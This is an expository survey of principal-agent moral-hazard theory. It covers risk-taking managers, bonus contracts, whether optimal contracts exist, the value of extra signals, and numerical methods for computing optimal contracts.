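Fund managers may be tempted to take too much risk. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies a risk-neutral manager who chooses whether to work and how risky a portfolio to hold. Expected return is highest at an intermediate level of risk. Pay cannot be negative, and it cannot fall as the return rises, because the manager can secretly reduce the reported return.

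Debt, which Innes shows is optimal under MLRP, works badly when the manager can choose risk. It gives him all of the return above some level, so he gains from extra risk even when it lowers the expected return. Palomino and Prat prove that no contract that is strictly convex or strictly concave throughout induces the efficient level of risk. A fixed bonus for any return above a threshold is neither, so it can induce that level.

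In one example, returns are spread evenly between 4 and 6 at low risk, 3.2 and 7.2 at medium risk, and 0 and 10 at high risk. Medium risk has the highest mean, 5.2, compared with 5 for the others. If the manager earns a bonus for returns above 5, his chance of earning it is 55 percent at medium risk and 50 percent at low or high risk, so he chooses medium risk. He would choose low risk if the threshold were 4.5 and high risk if it were 5.8.

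If a manager who does not work can hold only a riskless asset, the principal can often choose a threshold that induces efficient risk and a bonus that just covers the cost of effort. When returns are distributed symmetrically, the right threshold is the mean return of the efficient portfolio, which must exceed the riskless return.

A manager who does no work can usually gamble as well, and he then has some chance of earning the bonus. Let p_H be the chance of passing the threshold with effort and p_L the chance without it. If effort costs c, the bonus must be c/(p_H − p_L), so expected pay is

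c p_H / (p_H − p_L).

The principal saves money by making p_H large relative to p_L. If portfolios are held fixed, a higher threshold helps because it lowers p_L by a larger proportion than p_H. But it also encourages more risk, which makes it harder to tell a manager who works from one who does not. When effort has a small effect and a small cost, the best threshold for the principal depends on how quickly expected return falls as risk moves away from the efficient level. If it falls quickly, the principal sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk, whereas if it falls slowly, the threshold is low and the manager takes too little.

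Palomino and Prat prove that some bonus contract is optimal in this general case only if the first-order approach is valid for the choice of risk. They point out that Rogerson's and Jewitt's conditions cannot establish that the approach is valid, because both include MLRP. They suggest solving the relaxed problem and then checking the answer.

### When the agent can gamble freely

A threshold bonus stops working if the agent can learn what his output will be and then gamble. Suppose the bonus is 10 for any output of at least 10, and the agent learns that his output will be 8. He can take a fair bet that changes output to 10 with probability 4/5 and to 0 otherwise, which raises his expected pay from 0 to 8. A similar fair bet works from any output between 0 and 10, so the bonus in effect pays him one unit for each unit of output in that range.

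Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, analyse an agent who can add any noise that leaves expected output unchanged, at no cost. He gambles wherever his utility from pay is convex in output, and his expected utility becomes the lowest concave schedule that lies on or above the original one. If the principal offers that schedule directly, the agent has the same incentives and no reason to gamble, and the principal is at least as well off. So the principal need only consider contracts that make the agent's utility concave in output.

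For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, this constraint binds everywhere. The principal would like to concentrate pay on the highest outputs but cannot, and a linear contract is optimal. For a risk-averse agent, the constraint may bind only at some outputs. Barron and colleagues show that utility from pay is linear in output where it binds, and that the usual wage formula can apply elsewhere. If limited liability gives the agent more than his reservation utility, utility from pay is linear over all outputs that suggest less than the intended effort.

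These contracts look like the opposite of those in *Initiative*, where pay becomes steeper as output rises. Such option-like pay gives an agent who might play safe a reason to accept risk. A contract for an agent who can gamble freely must avoid giving that reason, so option-like pay would make the problem worse.

When the agent can gamble, the optimal contract makes the agent's utility from pay concave in output. Barron and colleagues assume MLRP for output before any gambling, but their argument for this concavity does not use it. Under additive noise, as in the discussion of Jewitt's conditions, the concavity means that only small deviations matter, even if the noise has heavy tails or several humps. But if output can take any real value, the wage floor again rules out every such contract except a flat wage.

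No paper yet characterizes the optimal contract for additive noise that is not log-concave when the agent is risk averse, cannot gamble, and chooses from a continuous range of efforts. Ke and Ryan's general method assumes MLRP, and Azevedo and Wolff's theorem usually does not apply to Student-t noise. For Cauchy noise with square-root utility and a quadratic effort cost, the solution is known for intended efforts up to twice the noise's scale parameter. Beyond that, no theorem identifies which distant deviations bind, how many do, or how they change the shape of pay.

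## What can be proved about optimal contracts without solving for them?

Most theorems about optimal contracts describe what a contract must look like if it is optimal, so they tell us something only if an optimal contract exists. Existence depends mainly on how severely the principal can punish the agent, and little on the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP). Several results about the value of information and the effect of the agent's wealth also hold without MLRP.

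### Punishments that almost never happen

The problem for which Mirrlees showed that no best contract exists combines normal noise with an agent whose utility can fall without limit. Let the noise have a standard deviation of 1, with distribution function Φ and density φ, and let P be the utility that the agent loses if output is below the cutoff k. A little more effort reduces the chance of punishment at the rate φ(k − a), so the agent's utility is flat at the intended action a if

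P φ(k − a) = c′(a).

If k is below every effort the agent can choose, his expected utility is concave in effort, so he cannot gain from a distant deviation. The expected punishment is

P Φ(k − a) = c′(a) Φ(k − a)/φ(k − a).

The average score of the outputs below k is −φ(k − a)/Φ(k − a), so the expected punishment equals the marginal cost of effort divided by the absolute value of that average. Under normal noise, the score falls without limit as output falls, so the principal can make the expected punishment as small as she likes by lowering k. The expected wage then approaches the first best, which is what she would pay if effort were observable.

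The table compares normal noise with Cauchy noise of scale 1, when the marginal cost of effort is 1.

| Distance of cutoff below intended effort | Chance of punishment, normal | Expected punishment, normal | Chance of punishment, Cauchy | Expected punishment, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.42 | 15% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.19 | 6.3% | 5.1 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 0.10 | 3.2% | 10.1 |

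Under normal noise, a cutoff 5 below the intended effort requires an implausibly large punishment, about 670,000 units of utility. Under Cauchy noise, very low outputs are weak evidence of shirking, so the best cutoff is only about 0.43 below the intended effort. The expected punishment there is 1.38, and lowering the cutoff further raises it. Punishing only outputs in a narrow window around the one with the lowest score brings the expected punishment close to 1, but never below it.

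The same limit applies to every contract when the score is bounded, as it is for all Student-t noise. If the score always lies between −S and S, the covariance between the score and the agent's utility from pay is at most S times the average distance of that utility from its mean. The covariance must equal c′(a), so this average distance is at least c′(a)/S. The agent must therefore bear a minimum amount of risk, and the principal's cost exceeds the first-best cost by at least a fixed amount.

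### A bounded score is not enough

An optimal contract can fail to exist even when the score is bounded. Kadan and Swinkels (2006), in *Moral Hazard with Bounded Payments*, described a lower bound on the score as key to their existence proof, which they presented as covering problems with and without a limit on how little the agent can be paid. Moroni and Swinkels (2014), in *Existence and non-existence in the moral hazard problem*, showed that if utility falls to minus infinity at a finite level of wealth, as ln(w) does at zero, then no optimal contract exists for some effort costs. Their counterexamples do not depend on an unbounded likelihood ratio, and the first-order approach is valid in them.

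An example with Cauchy noise can be solved by hand. Suppose the noise has scale 1, the agent's utility from a wage w is ln(w), and the only restriction on wages is that they be positive. The disutility of effort a is 2a², the intended effort is 1/2, and the reservation utility is −0.5. If effort were observable, a flat wage of 1 would be enough.

With logarithmic utility, the usual wage formula is w(y) = λ + μ s(y). The score s(y) falls as low as −1, so the wage stays positive only if μ is no larger than λ. The agent's marginal return to effort is highest when μ = λ, where it equals 1. But the marginal cost of effort at 1/2 is 2, so no contract that fits the formula can induce that effort.

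The principal can supply the missing incentive by adding an extreme punishment in a narrow window around an output of −0.5, where the score is lowest. As the window narrows, the expected wage falls toward 2e (about 5.44) but never reaches it, so no optimal contract exists. Heavy tails keep the principal far from the first best, which rules out Mirrlees's near-perfect contracts, but they do not guarantee that an optimal contract exists.

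Moroni and Swinkels find that an optimal contract always exists when the agent's utility has a finite lower bound, which limits how severely the agent can be punished. In the remaining case, where utility falls to minus infinity only as wealth also falls to minus infinity, an optimal contract exists for every specification of effort costs if and only if the agent remains risk averse as wealth falls without limit.

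### General conditions for existence

Early existence proofs restricted the contracts the principal could consider. Holmstrom's 1979 article bounded the wage and also limited how much it could rise and fall in total as output varied. The second limit has no economic motivation, and it might exclude a contract that is better than any it allows. Grossman and Hart avoided such restrictions, but only for finitely many outputs.

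Kadan, Reny and Swinkels (2017), in *Existence of Optimal Mechanisms in Principal-Agent Problems*, proved existence without restricting the form of the contract in advance. Their theorem also covers agents with private information, several signals and rewards other than money. For the standard problem in this report, the following conditions are enough:

- The set of actions is closed and bounded, and the output density is positive everywhere and continuous in output and the action.
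- The agent's utility and the principal's losses are bounded below.
- u(w)/w approaches zero as the wage grows.
- At least one contract induces some action at a finite expected loss.

The conditions do not require MLRP or a valid first-order approach. Kadan and colleagues show in their 2011 draft that output can be unbounded if expected revenue has an upper limit across the available actions.

The proof uses the limit of a sequence of contracts whose costs approach the lowest possible level. The wage schedules may not converge. Suppose the n-th contract pays 2 if the n-th decimal digit of output is even and 0 if it is odd. The wage at a given output can then keep switching between 0 and 2 as n grows. But the joint distribution of output and pay converges to one in which the wage is 0 or 2 with equal probability at every output. Kadan and colleagues therefore allow contracts that pay by lottery.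 Because expected costs are bounded, very large payments must be rare, which guarantees that some subsequence of the joint distributions converges.

It remains to show that the limit still induces the intended action. The lower bound on utility ensures that a deviation cannot become more attractive in the limit. In Mirrlees's example, where utility has no lower bound, the threat that deters shirking moves out to ever lower outputs and vanishes in the limit. The condition on u(w)/w prevents a similar loss of incentives from rewards. If ever larger and rarer payments could supply a fixed amount of expected utility at a bounded cost, that utility would vanish in the limit, along with the agent's reason to choose the intended action.

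This explains why the earlier problem with Cauchy noise and a risk-neutral agent had no best contract despite the wage floor. For a risk-neutral agent, u(w)/w does not approach zero.

In the standard problem, the lotteries are needed only for the proof. The principal can replace any lottery with a sure wage that the agent values equally, which leaves incentives unchanged. Because the agent is risk-averse, this wage is lower than the lottery's average, so the principal saves money. Kadan and colleagues give examples of other problems in which the optimal contract has to randomize, including some with finitely many possible rewards.

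These conditions settle whether an optimal contract exists for most heavy-tailed noise. For example, one exists if effort lies in a closed interval, the noise is Student-t with more than one degree of freedom, the lowest wage is zero and utility is the square root of pay. Even under Cauchy noise, which has no mean, if some contract can induce an action at a finite expected cost, there is a cheapest contract that induces it.

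### When is an extra signal worth using?

Suppose the principal can also observe a signal z, such as an audit result or a customer's rating. As *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* states it, Holmstrom's informativeness principle assumes that the first-order approach is valid. The signal is then worthless for inducing action a if and only if the score,

f_a(y, z|a) / f(y, z|a),

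depends on y alone. The principle is attractive because it tells a firm what to measure without anyone having to work out the contract.

The principle fails in the following example, where the binding deviation is large. The agent chooses effort a between 0 and 1, at cost a. The project succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.6a². The signal z is 1 with probability 1/2 + a(1 − a)/2 and 0 otherwise, independently of success given effort. The principal wants an effort of 1.

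At that effort, success has a score of 2.5 if z is 0 and 0.5 if z is 1, so the signal is highly informative about small reductions in effort, but the cheapest contract ignores it. A bonus for success worth 1/0.6, or about 1.67 units of utility, makes the agent indifferent between an effort of 1 and no effort. Under this contract, an agent who chooses an effort a between 0 and 1 loses 1 − a² in expected utility from pay and saves only 1 − a, so the constraints against those deviations do not bind. The signal cannot help deter zero effort, because z is a fair coin toss whether effort is 0 or 1.

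The paper's first example reverses Rogerson's convexity condition, so that effort has increasing rather than diminishing returns. If the likelihood ratio between the highest and lowest efforts also rises with output, the only deviation the contract must deter is to the lowest effort.

The paper also describes a manager who can choose a project that suits the firm, shirk, or pursue a pet project. Records of time spent in the office reveal shirking, but they don't help if the manager's real temptation is the pet project, which also takes place in the office. An audit of the project itself could help.

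### A stronger test

The principal may not know which deviation binds, so the paper uses a stronger condition. A signal is *globally informative* if, for every other action, there is some output at which the signal changes the likelihood ratio between that action and the intended one. Such a signal has value if there are finitely many actions, outputs and signals, a flat wage cannot induce the intended action at the first-best cost, and exactly one incentive constraint binds.

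There are exceptions if several constraints bind. The next example adapts one from the paper by giving the agent square-root utility and a reservation utility of 4. High effort costs 1, and the two ways of shirking cost nothing.

| Result and signal | High effort | Shirking, type A | Shirking, type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, z = 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Success, z = 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Failure, z = 0 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
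| Failure, z = 1 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

After a success, the signal distinguishes high effort from each type of shirking. Paying more when z is 0 helps deter type B but makes type A more tempting by the same amount, so the cheapest contract pays 81 for success and 1 for failure, whatever the signal.

A small change in the agent's costs upsets this balance. If type A costs the agent 0.1 instead of nothing, deterring it becomes slightly easier. The best contract then pays about 84.6 for success when z is 0 and 70.6 when z is 1, with 1.44 for failure. The signal reduces the expected wage from 41 to about 39.5. The paper proves that a globally informative signal has value for all probabilities and effort costs except a set of measure zero.

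No weaker condition is sufficient without restrictions on preferences. If a signal fails the test for even one deviation, then for some range of effort costs and probabilities that deviation is the only one that binds, and the signal is worthless. One half of Holmstrom's principle still holds. A signal that affects none of the likelihood ratios between the intended action and its alternatives never has any value.

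### Comparing whole information systems

Firms often have to choose between two sources of information, neither of which includes the other. The statistician David Blackwell proposed a way to compare them. Source X is better than source Y if one could reproduce Y by taking the reading from X and adding noise that does not depend on the action:

f_Y(y|a) = ∫ κ(y|x) f_X(x|a) dx for every action a,

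where κ(y|x) is the probability density of reporting y when X shows x. Grossman and Hart used this order in 1983 to show that better information never raises the cost of inducing an action. Ke seems to contradict them, claiming that without the first-order approach Blackwell's condition is not sufficient unless MLRP holds.

Grossman and Hart are right, and a short argument shows that their conclusion needs neither assumption. Take any contract based on Y that gives the agent utility v(y). A principal who sees X can instead give the agent, at each reading x, the average utility he would have received after the noise was added:

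∫ κ(y|x) v(y) dy.

The agent's expected utility is the same as before at every action, so he still accepts the contract and chooses the intended action. The new contract also respects the wage floor, because it averages utilities that were above the floor. The principal pays no more on average, because she has removed risk that the agent disliked. More detailed information can lower her cost substantially. In the earlier example with three outputs, a principal who sees only whether output reached 2 has to pay 20 on average to induce high effort, compared with 5.5 for one who sees the exact output. MLRP fails in that example, but Blackwell's order still ranks the two kinds of information correctly.

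Ke's negative claim comes from a step in the proof that does not work without MLRP. The proof must show that two measures of evidence, the score and the likelihood ratio for a distant deviation, are jointly more spread out under X than under Y. It averages the X measures over all cases with the same Y score. Without MLRP, two Y readings can have the same score but different likelihood ratios for the distant deviation, so this average gives the wrong ratio. Averaging over cases with the same Y reading avoids the problem, because given Y = y, the average of f_X(x|â)/f_X(x|a) is f_Y(y|â)/f_Y(y|a) and the average X score is the Y score. Blackwell's condition therefore implies the joint spread that the proof needs.

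Ke also claims that Holmstrom's principle still holds in both directions. This goes against the example with two types of shirking, where the signal is informative but has no value for inducing any of the three actions. According to a further corollary, it is enough under MLRP for the score to be more spread out under X. Its proof relies on a proposition that assumes Blackwell's condition, which the corollary omits.

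Ke's general criterion is easier to rescue. It compares how widely the right side of the wage formula varies under the two sources, but it allows for only one distant deviation, because it relies on the one-constraint solution method that fails in general. With finitely many actions, the criterion becomes sufficient if it includes every deviation. Source X is at least as good as Y for inducing a if, for all nonnegative multipliers μ_j, the sum

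Σ μ_j [1 − f(·|a_j)/f(·|a)]

is a mean-preserving spread under X of what it is under Y, meaning that it has the same average but is more variable. More variation in the evidence makes it cheaper for the principal to reward the agent where rewards do the most good.

### The cost of a higher floor and a better outside option

A similar argument shows how the principal's costs respond to the agent's circumstances. Kadan and Swinkels (2013), in *On the moral hazard problem without the first-order approach*, consider what happens when the lowest permitted wage and the reservation utility rise together. Suppose both rise by ε in utility terms. If a contract worked before, adding ε to the agent's utility at every output gives a contract that works now, because the addition is the same whatever the agent does. Each unit of utility costs 1/u′(w(y)) at output y. So for a small ε, the principal's cost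 rises at the rate

E[1/u′(w(y)) | a] = ∫ f(y|a) / u′(w(y)) dy.

This is the shadow value of tightening the two constraints together. It depends on the noise only through the wages the agent actually receives, and the result holds whichever deviations bind.

In the three-output example with wages of 0.25, 9 and 0.25, the value of 1/u′(w) is 1, 6 and 1, so its average is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4. The wage floor does not bind, so the whole average comes from the participation constraint and equals the value of λ found earlier. If the principal sees only whether output reached 2, the wages are 0 and 25 and the average is 8. The agent gets more than the reservation utility in this case, so the whole average comes from the wage floor.

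### Richer agents

Kadan and Swinkels used their formula to study how the agent's wealth affects the principal. The direction of the effect can be worked out for any noise. Suppose that the agent has wealth W and could earn a sure wage r elsewhere, and that the principal cannot pay less than some amount m, which is no higher than r. An extra dollar of wealth raises the reservation utility by u′(W + r), and raises the utility of an agent who is paid the minimum by at least as much. It also supplies one dollar of whatever final wealth the contract has to deliver. The expected wage for a given action therefore changes by at least

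u′(W + r) E[1/u′(W + w(y)) | a] − 1.

This is positive if the agent's preferences satisfy Jewitt's requirement that ω be concave, as logarithmic and square-root utility do. Then the average of 1/u′ is at least as high as its value at the sure wealth that the agent likes as much as the contract. That sure wealth must exceed W + r, because the contract also has to compensate the agent for effort. So each action costs more to induce from a richer agent, and the principal's profit is lower.

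With logarithmic utility, the expression is the agent's expected final wealth divided by W + r, minus 1. If W and r are both $50,000 and the contract gives the agent an expected final wealth of $120,000, each extra dollar of initial wealth raises the expected wage by 20 cents, as long as the minimum payment does not bind. For agents with little aversion to risk, such as those whose utility is proportional to wealth raised to a power above 1/2, extra initial wealth can lower the expected wage.

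### How much effort to ask for

The principal may respond to tighter constraints by asking for a different action. If the agent's utility is ln(w), raising both constraints by ε multiplies the wages in every cheapest contract by e^ε. Every action then costs e^ε times as much to induce, so the principal never switches to one that cost more before. Switching to a cheaper action lowers expected output, since otherwise the principal would have preferred that action from the start.

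With square-root utility, the cost of inducing an action rises by 2ε times the agent's expected utility from pay, plus ε². If the participation constraint binds at every action, that expected utility is Ū + c(a). The increase is therefore larger for actions with higher disutility c(a), and the principal asks for the same effort or less. Both results hold for any noise distribution.

Changing only one of the two constraints is harder to analyse, because the formula gives only the sum of their shadow values. If the floor does not bind, the whole sum comes from the outside option, and if the agent gets more than the reservation utility, it all comes from the floor. When both constraints bind, more assumptions are needed. *Minimum payments and induced effort in moral hazard problems* (Kadan and Swinkels, 2013) gives conditions on the signal and the agent's utility under which a higher minimum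 payment reduces the effort that the principal induces.

Their 2006 draft shows how much more one can prove when MLRP holds and the first-order approach is valid. Suppose the minimum payment rises and effort stays the same. If the participation constraint binds, the agent receives only the minimum over a longer range of outputs, and pay rises more steeply above that range. If it does not bind, the agent is paid more at every output.

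The draft also warns against judging the effect of a minimum wage by whether anyone earns it. Without a legal minimum, a firm's best contract might require a salesperson to pay the firm $10,000 after a poor period. If the law forbids negative pay, the firm may do best to aim for a different level of effort, with a contract that never pays less than $20,000. The legal minimum of zero then changes the contract and reduces the firm's profit, even though no employee is ever paid zero.

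## Can the optimal contract be computed anyway?

For an agent with one task and one measure of output, a computer can find the optimal contract in almost any numerical example, whether or not the first-order approach is valid. The methods differ in what they restrict to a grid and in whether they can guarantee that no better contract exists. The newest ones take a fraction of a second. Computation becomes much harder when output has many dimensions.

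### Linear programming with lotteries

The oldest of these methods puts actions, outputs and wages on finite grids. The principal chooses a probability π(a, y, w) for every combination of a recommended action, an output and a wage. If she recommends a, the agent must not gain from choosing a′ instead:

Σ π(a, y, w) [u(w) − c(a)] ≥ Σ π(a, y, w) [f(y|a′)/f(y|a)] [u(w) − c(a′)],

where both sums run over outputs and wages. The likelihood ratio on the right converts the probabilities under a into those under a′. Since u(w) is a known number at every wage on the grid, the constraint is linear in the probabilities, and so are the principal's profit and the participation constraint. A linear program has no false local optima, so the solver finds the best lottery that the grid allows, whatever the shape of the noise.

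The drawback is the size of the program. With 100 actions, 50 outputs and 100 wages, it has half a million unknown probabilities and 9,900 incentive constraints. Prescott (1998), in *Computing Moral Hazard Problems Using the Dantzig-Wolfe Decomposition Algorithm*, made larger problems practical by splitting the program into subproblems. The program can be split because each incentive constraint involves the probabilities for only one recommended action.

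A coarse wage grid also distorts the contract. In the earlier three-output example, the optimal wages are 0.25, 9 and 0.25. If the grid allows only whole numbers, the program replaces each wage of 0.25 with an even chance of 0 or 1. This gives the agent the same expected utility but raises the expected wage from 5.5 to 5.6.

The same technique works for repeated relationships, where the principal can also reward the agent with promises about the future. QuantEcon's *Repeated Moral Hazard* solves one linear program for each level of utility promised to the agent, then solves them all again until the principal's values converge.

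### Equilibrium constraints

Judd and Su (2005), in *Computation of Moral-Hazard Problems*, keep a finite list of actions but let wages take any value. The agent chooses a probability δⱼ for each action aⱼ. Let Uⱼ be the expected utility from that action and U* the average that the agent gets from his chosen mixture. He is choosing optimally if, for every action,

δⱼ ≥ 0, U* − Uⱼ ≥ 0 and δⱼ(U* − Uⱼ) = 0.

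The last condition means that the agent puts no probability on any action that is worse than the best one. Optimization specialists call a problem with such conditions a mathematical program with equilibrium constraints. With 100 actions and 50 outputs, this problem has about 150 unknowns instead of half a million.

The smaller program is not convex, because the conditions join separate regions, one for each action the agent might choose. A solver can stop at the best contract in the wrong region. Judd and Su therefore combine the two methods, and the result is at least as good as the linear program's solution. It still may not be the global optimum, as Su states in *Equilibrium Programming and Leader-Follower Games*.

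In *Endogenous Selection and Moral Hazard in Compensation Contracts*, Armstrong, Larcker and Su (2010) used equilibrium constraints to study executives' pay. They ran two solvers from 100 starting points, which makes a poor local solution less likely but does not rule it out. In their model the stock price is lognormal and effort shifts the mean of its logarithm, so the monotone likelihood ratio property (MLRP) holds. Contracts consist of salary, stock and options, so pay cannot fall as the price rises. Armstrong, Larcker and Su suggest allowing more general contracts, which could include pay that falls as the price rises.

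### Proving that no deviation pays

If the contract is computed on a grid of actions, the agent might still prefer an action between two grid points. Renner and Schmedders (2015) avoid the grid in *A Polynomial Optimization Approach to Principal-Agent Problems* when the agent's expected utility is a ratio of polynomials in his action. They replace the agent's problem of choosing an action with an equivalent system of equations and inequalities.

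The earlier contracts for Cauchy noise show how algebra can rule out every deviation at once. When the intended action was 1, the agent's loss from choosing a instead was

U(1) − U(a) = (a − 1)²(a² + 3) / (4[4 + (a − 1)²]).

Every factor is positive or zero, so no deviation pays. When the intended action was 3, the first-order approach gave a contract for which

U(3) − U(a) = (a − 3)²(a² − 5) / (4[4 + (a − 3)²]).

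This is negative whenever a is below √5 (about 2.24), so the agent gains from any effort below that level. Polynomial optimization searches systematically for expressions whose sign is obvious because they are built from squares.

If the principal's expected utility is also a polynomial and the agent's is a ratio of polynomials in the wage, Renner and Schmedders can find the global optimum of the resulting program. For other utility functions, they first approximate the agent's expected utility with a polynomial, so the answer is only approximate. The method also extends to agents with several tasks.

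### Convex programming

Azevedo and Wolff solve the convex program in utilities described earlier, with outputs and actions on grids. In one example, they use 201 outputs and 200 actions. They use no lotteries or wage grid, and a standard solver is guaranteed to find the global optimum of the discretized problem.

The computed wage can nevertheless be erratic at outputs that almost never occur. In that example, output is normal with a standard deviation of 10 around an intended action of 100 (in thousands of dollars). An output of 180 is about 10⁻¹⁴ times as likely as one of 100. Changing the wage there has almost no effect on the principal's cost or the agent's incentives, so the solver may not compute it accurately. The expected wage and the wages near the middle of the distribution are still accurate. Someone looking at a plot of the computed contract could mistake the jagged tails for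 a feature of the optimal contract.

Heavy tails cause a different problem, because a finite grid can leave out extreme outputs where wages still affect the answer. With a Cauchy density, a grid that covers ten scale units on either side of the intended action omits more than 6 percent of the probability. Spacing the grid by probability instead of output avoids this.

### The active-set algorithm

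Azevedo and Wolff's faster method starts with the first-order approach and adds only the distant deviations that turn out to matter. For a list of deviations a₁, …, aₙ, the wage above the floor satisfies

1/u′(w(y)) = λ + μ s(y) + Σ μⱼ [1 − f(y|aⱼ)/f(y|a₀)].

The multipliers are the only unknowns, and the algorithm finds them by maximizing a function called the dual. For given multipliers, the dual is the minimum, over all contracts, of the expected wage plus the sum of each multiplier times the amount by which the contract violates the corresponding constraint. Slack in a constraint counts as a negative violation. For any one contract, this total is linear in the multipliers, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Any local maximum of the dual is therefore a global maximum, for any noise, as long as the list of deviations is fixed. The dual's slope in each multiplier is the amount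 by which the minimizing contract violates the corresponding constraint, so the algorithm gets the slopes with almost no extra computation.

The algorithm goes through the following steps:

1. Start with an empty list of deviations, initial guesses for λ and μ, and a grid of outputs for calculating averages.
2. Store the density, the score and the likelihood-ratio terms at every output on the grid.
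3. Maximize the dual, starting from the multipliers found in the previous round.
4. Calculate the wage at each output from the formula.
5. Find the agent's best action under that wage. If it improves on the intended action by no more than a small tolerance, stop and return the wage.
6. Otherwise, add that action to the list with a multiplier of zero and go back to step 2.

The Cauchy example with an intended action of 3 takes more than one round. The table shows what happens if step 5 finds the agent's best action exactly.

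| Round | Deviations on the list | Expected wage | Agent's best action | Gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20.50 | 0 | 0.865 |
| 2 | 0 | 20.68 | 0.87 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0, 0.87 | 20.70 | 0.55 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0, 0.87, 0.55 | 20.70 | 0.72 | 0.0007 |

Under the true optimal contract, the agent is indifferent among the intended action, zero effort and an effort of about 0.67. The algorithm finds the zero-effort alternative immediately and then approaches the other from both sides. With a tolerance of 0.001, it stops after the fourth round. The expected wage never exceeds the true minimum, because each round imposes only some of the incentive constraints.

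Azevedo and Wolff warn that the process may never end, because the agent has a continuum of actions. It is guaranteed to end if effort lies in a bounded interval and, under every contract the algorithm tries, the agent's expected utility changes by at most L per unit of effort. The agent cannot gain from any action already on the list, so a new action that gains him more than the tolerance t must be at least t/L away from all of them. A bounded interval can hold only finitely many such actions. This argument assumes that each search finds the best deviation. If a search misses one, the algorithm may return a contract that is too cheap to induce the intended action.

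Azevedo and Wolff report that the algorithm solves all the examples in their paper. If it has difficulty, their implementation falls back on the convex solver to find more deviations. Restricting the agent to a finite grid of actions also worked well for them.

### How long the methods take

Azevedo and Wolff collected most of the running times below. The full problem includes choosing the action, while cost minimization takes the action as given.

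| Method | Problem | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming with decomposition (Prescott, 2004) | Full problem, normal output, 100 actions and 50 outputs | 51 minutes |
| Equilibrium constraints (Armstrong and colleagues) | Full problem, lognormal output, 101 actions and 501 outputs | Several hours |
| Polynomial method (Renner and Schmedders) | Lognormal output, with pay limited to a fixed payment, equity and options | About 100 seconds |
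| Active set (Azevedo and Wolff) | Full problem, normal output | 93 to 356 milliseconds |
| Convex solver (Azevedo and Wolff) | Cost minimization | 230 to 240 milliseconds |
| Active set (Azevedo and Wolff) | Cost minimization | 3 to 14 milliseconds |

Azevedo and Wolff caution that the older times come from older hardware and different implementations, so the table does not measure how much better the newer algorithms are. The last two rows are the fairest comparison, and they suggest the active-set method is at least 16 times as fast as the convex solver. The active-set method has fewer unknowns because it solves for a few multipliers instead of a wage at each of 201 outputs.

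The algorithm is fast partly because it often stops after the first round, when the first-order approach is valid. Azevedo and Wolff's theorem predicts this when the agent's outside option is good enough. Heavy-tailed noise, as in the Cauchy example, tends to require more rounds, and each round adds another multiplier.

### Looking in only one direction

Bai and colleagues try to save the first-order approach instead of replacing it. In Mirrlees's example, their directional approach keeps the agent's first-order condition and adds the restrictions z ≤ 1 and a ≥ 0.5. Minimizing the principal's loss under these three constraints gives the true optimum.

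Choosing the restriction z ≤ 1 requires knowing where the agent would switch, so the circularity described earlier remains.

The paper's main theorem gives first-order conditions for an optimal contract. If other actions tie with the chosen one, the theorem requires a change in the contract that favors the chosen action and leaves the principal's payoff unchanged to first order.

Mirrlees's example does not satisfy this condition, because only lowering z favors the chosen action, and that raises the principal's loss. More generally, the condition fails whenever a no-jump constraint has a positive multiplier, because making the tied action less attractive then raises the principal's loss. The theorem therefore applies when distant actions tie with the chosen one but their constraints have zero multipliers, and it does not provide the missing terms of the wage formula when those multipliers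 are positive.

### When there are too many outputs to list

All these methods assume that the computer can go through the possible outputs one at a time. This is easy when the output is a single number such as revenue, but not when it is a long list of successes and failures. If the principal sees whether each of 30 tasks succeeded, there are more than a billion possible outputs. Yet if the tasks are independent given the agent's action, 30 probabilities for each action are enough to describe how likely every output is.

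*The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) studies such problems for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability. If the number of actions is fixed, an efficient algorithm can find a contract that earns the principal at least as much as the optimal one, provided the agent will forgo a small gain from deviating. If the number of actions can grow, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal profit unless P = NP, even if the agent will forgo a sufficiently small gain. If the agent will forgo a larger gain, a linear contract secures a fixed fraction of the first-best surplus.

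The hard part is finding the outputs at which to pay. With one deviation, the best evidence of effort is the output with the highest likelihood ratio, which the principal can find by considering each task separately. With several deviations, the best output depends on a weighted sum of likelihood ratios, each of which is a product over all the tasks. The principal can then no longer treat the tasks separately, because a success on one task may be strong evidence against one deviation but weak evidence against another.

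Risk aversion can make part of this problem easier. Suppose that the agent has square-root utility and the wage floor does not bind. The utility he gets from pay is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the likelihood-ratio terms. To find the weights, the principal needs only the variances and covariances of the likelihood ratios, and with independent tasks each of these is a simple product minus 1. Suppose that there are 20 tasks, and that each succeeds with probability 0.5 if the agent works and 0.4 if he shirks. The variance of the likelihood ratio is

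(0.4²/0.5 + 0.6²/0.5)²⁰ − 1 = 1.04²⁰ − 1 ≈ 1.19.

If shirking saves the agent one unit of effort cost, deterring it adds 1/1.19, or about 0.84, to the expected wage. The calculation doesn't require listing the million or so possible results. With more deviations, it becomes a small quadratic program with one unknown per deviation, and it doesn't use MLRP.

The floor makes the problem difficult again. In this example, an agent who fails at all 20 tasks gets about 31 units of utility less than average, so the formula is correct only if the average is at least that high. Failing every task is clearly the worst result when there is one deviation, but with many deviations, finding the lowest-paid result again requires searching over combinations of tasks. Other utility functions create other difficulties. With logarithmic utility, for example, the principal has to average a logarithm over all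 the results, and would probably have to estimate that average from a random sample.

Adding tasks also multiplies the agent's possible actions. If he divides his effort among five tasks and each has a grid of 100 effort levels, there are ten billion actions to check. The principal's problem belongs to a broader class in which one party optimizes subject to another's optimal response, and Bai and colleagues cite recent work showing that this class is computationally hard.

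### Does speed make the missing theory unimportant?

Azevedo and Wolff conclude that even when the first-order approach fails, the optimal contract "can be computed trivially". This is nearly true for the problems they study. A researcher who knows the distribution of output, the agent's utility and the cost of effort can check numerically whether the first-order approach is valid, instead of assuming it, and add the missing constraints if it is not. It is also harder to justify assuming two actions or linear pay just to avoid distant deviations.

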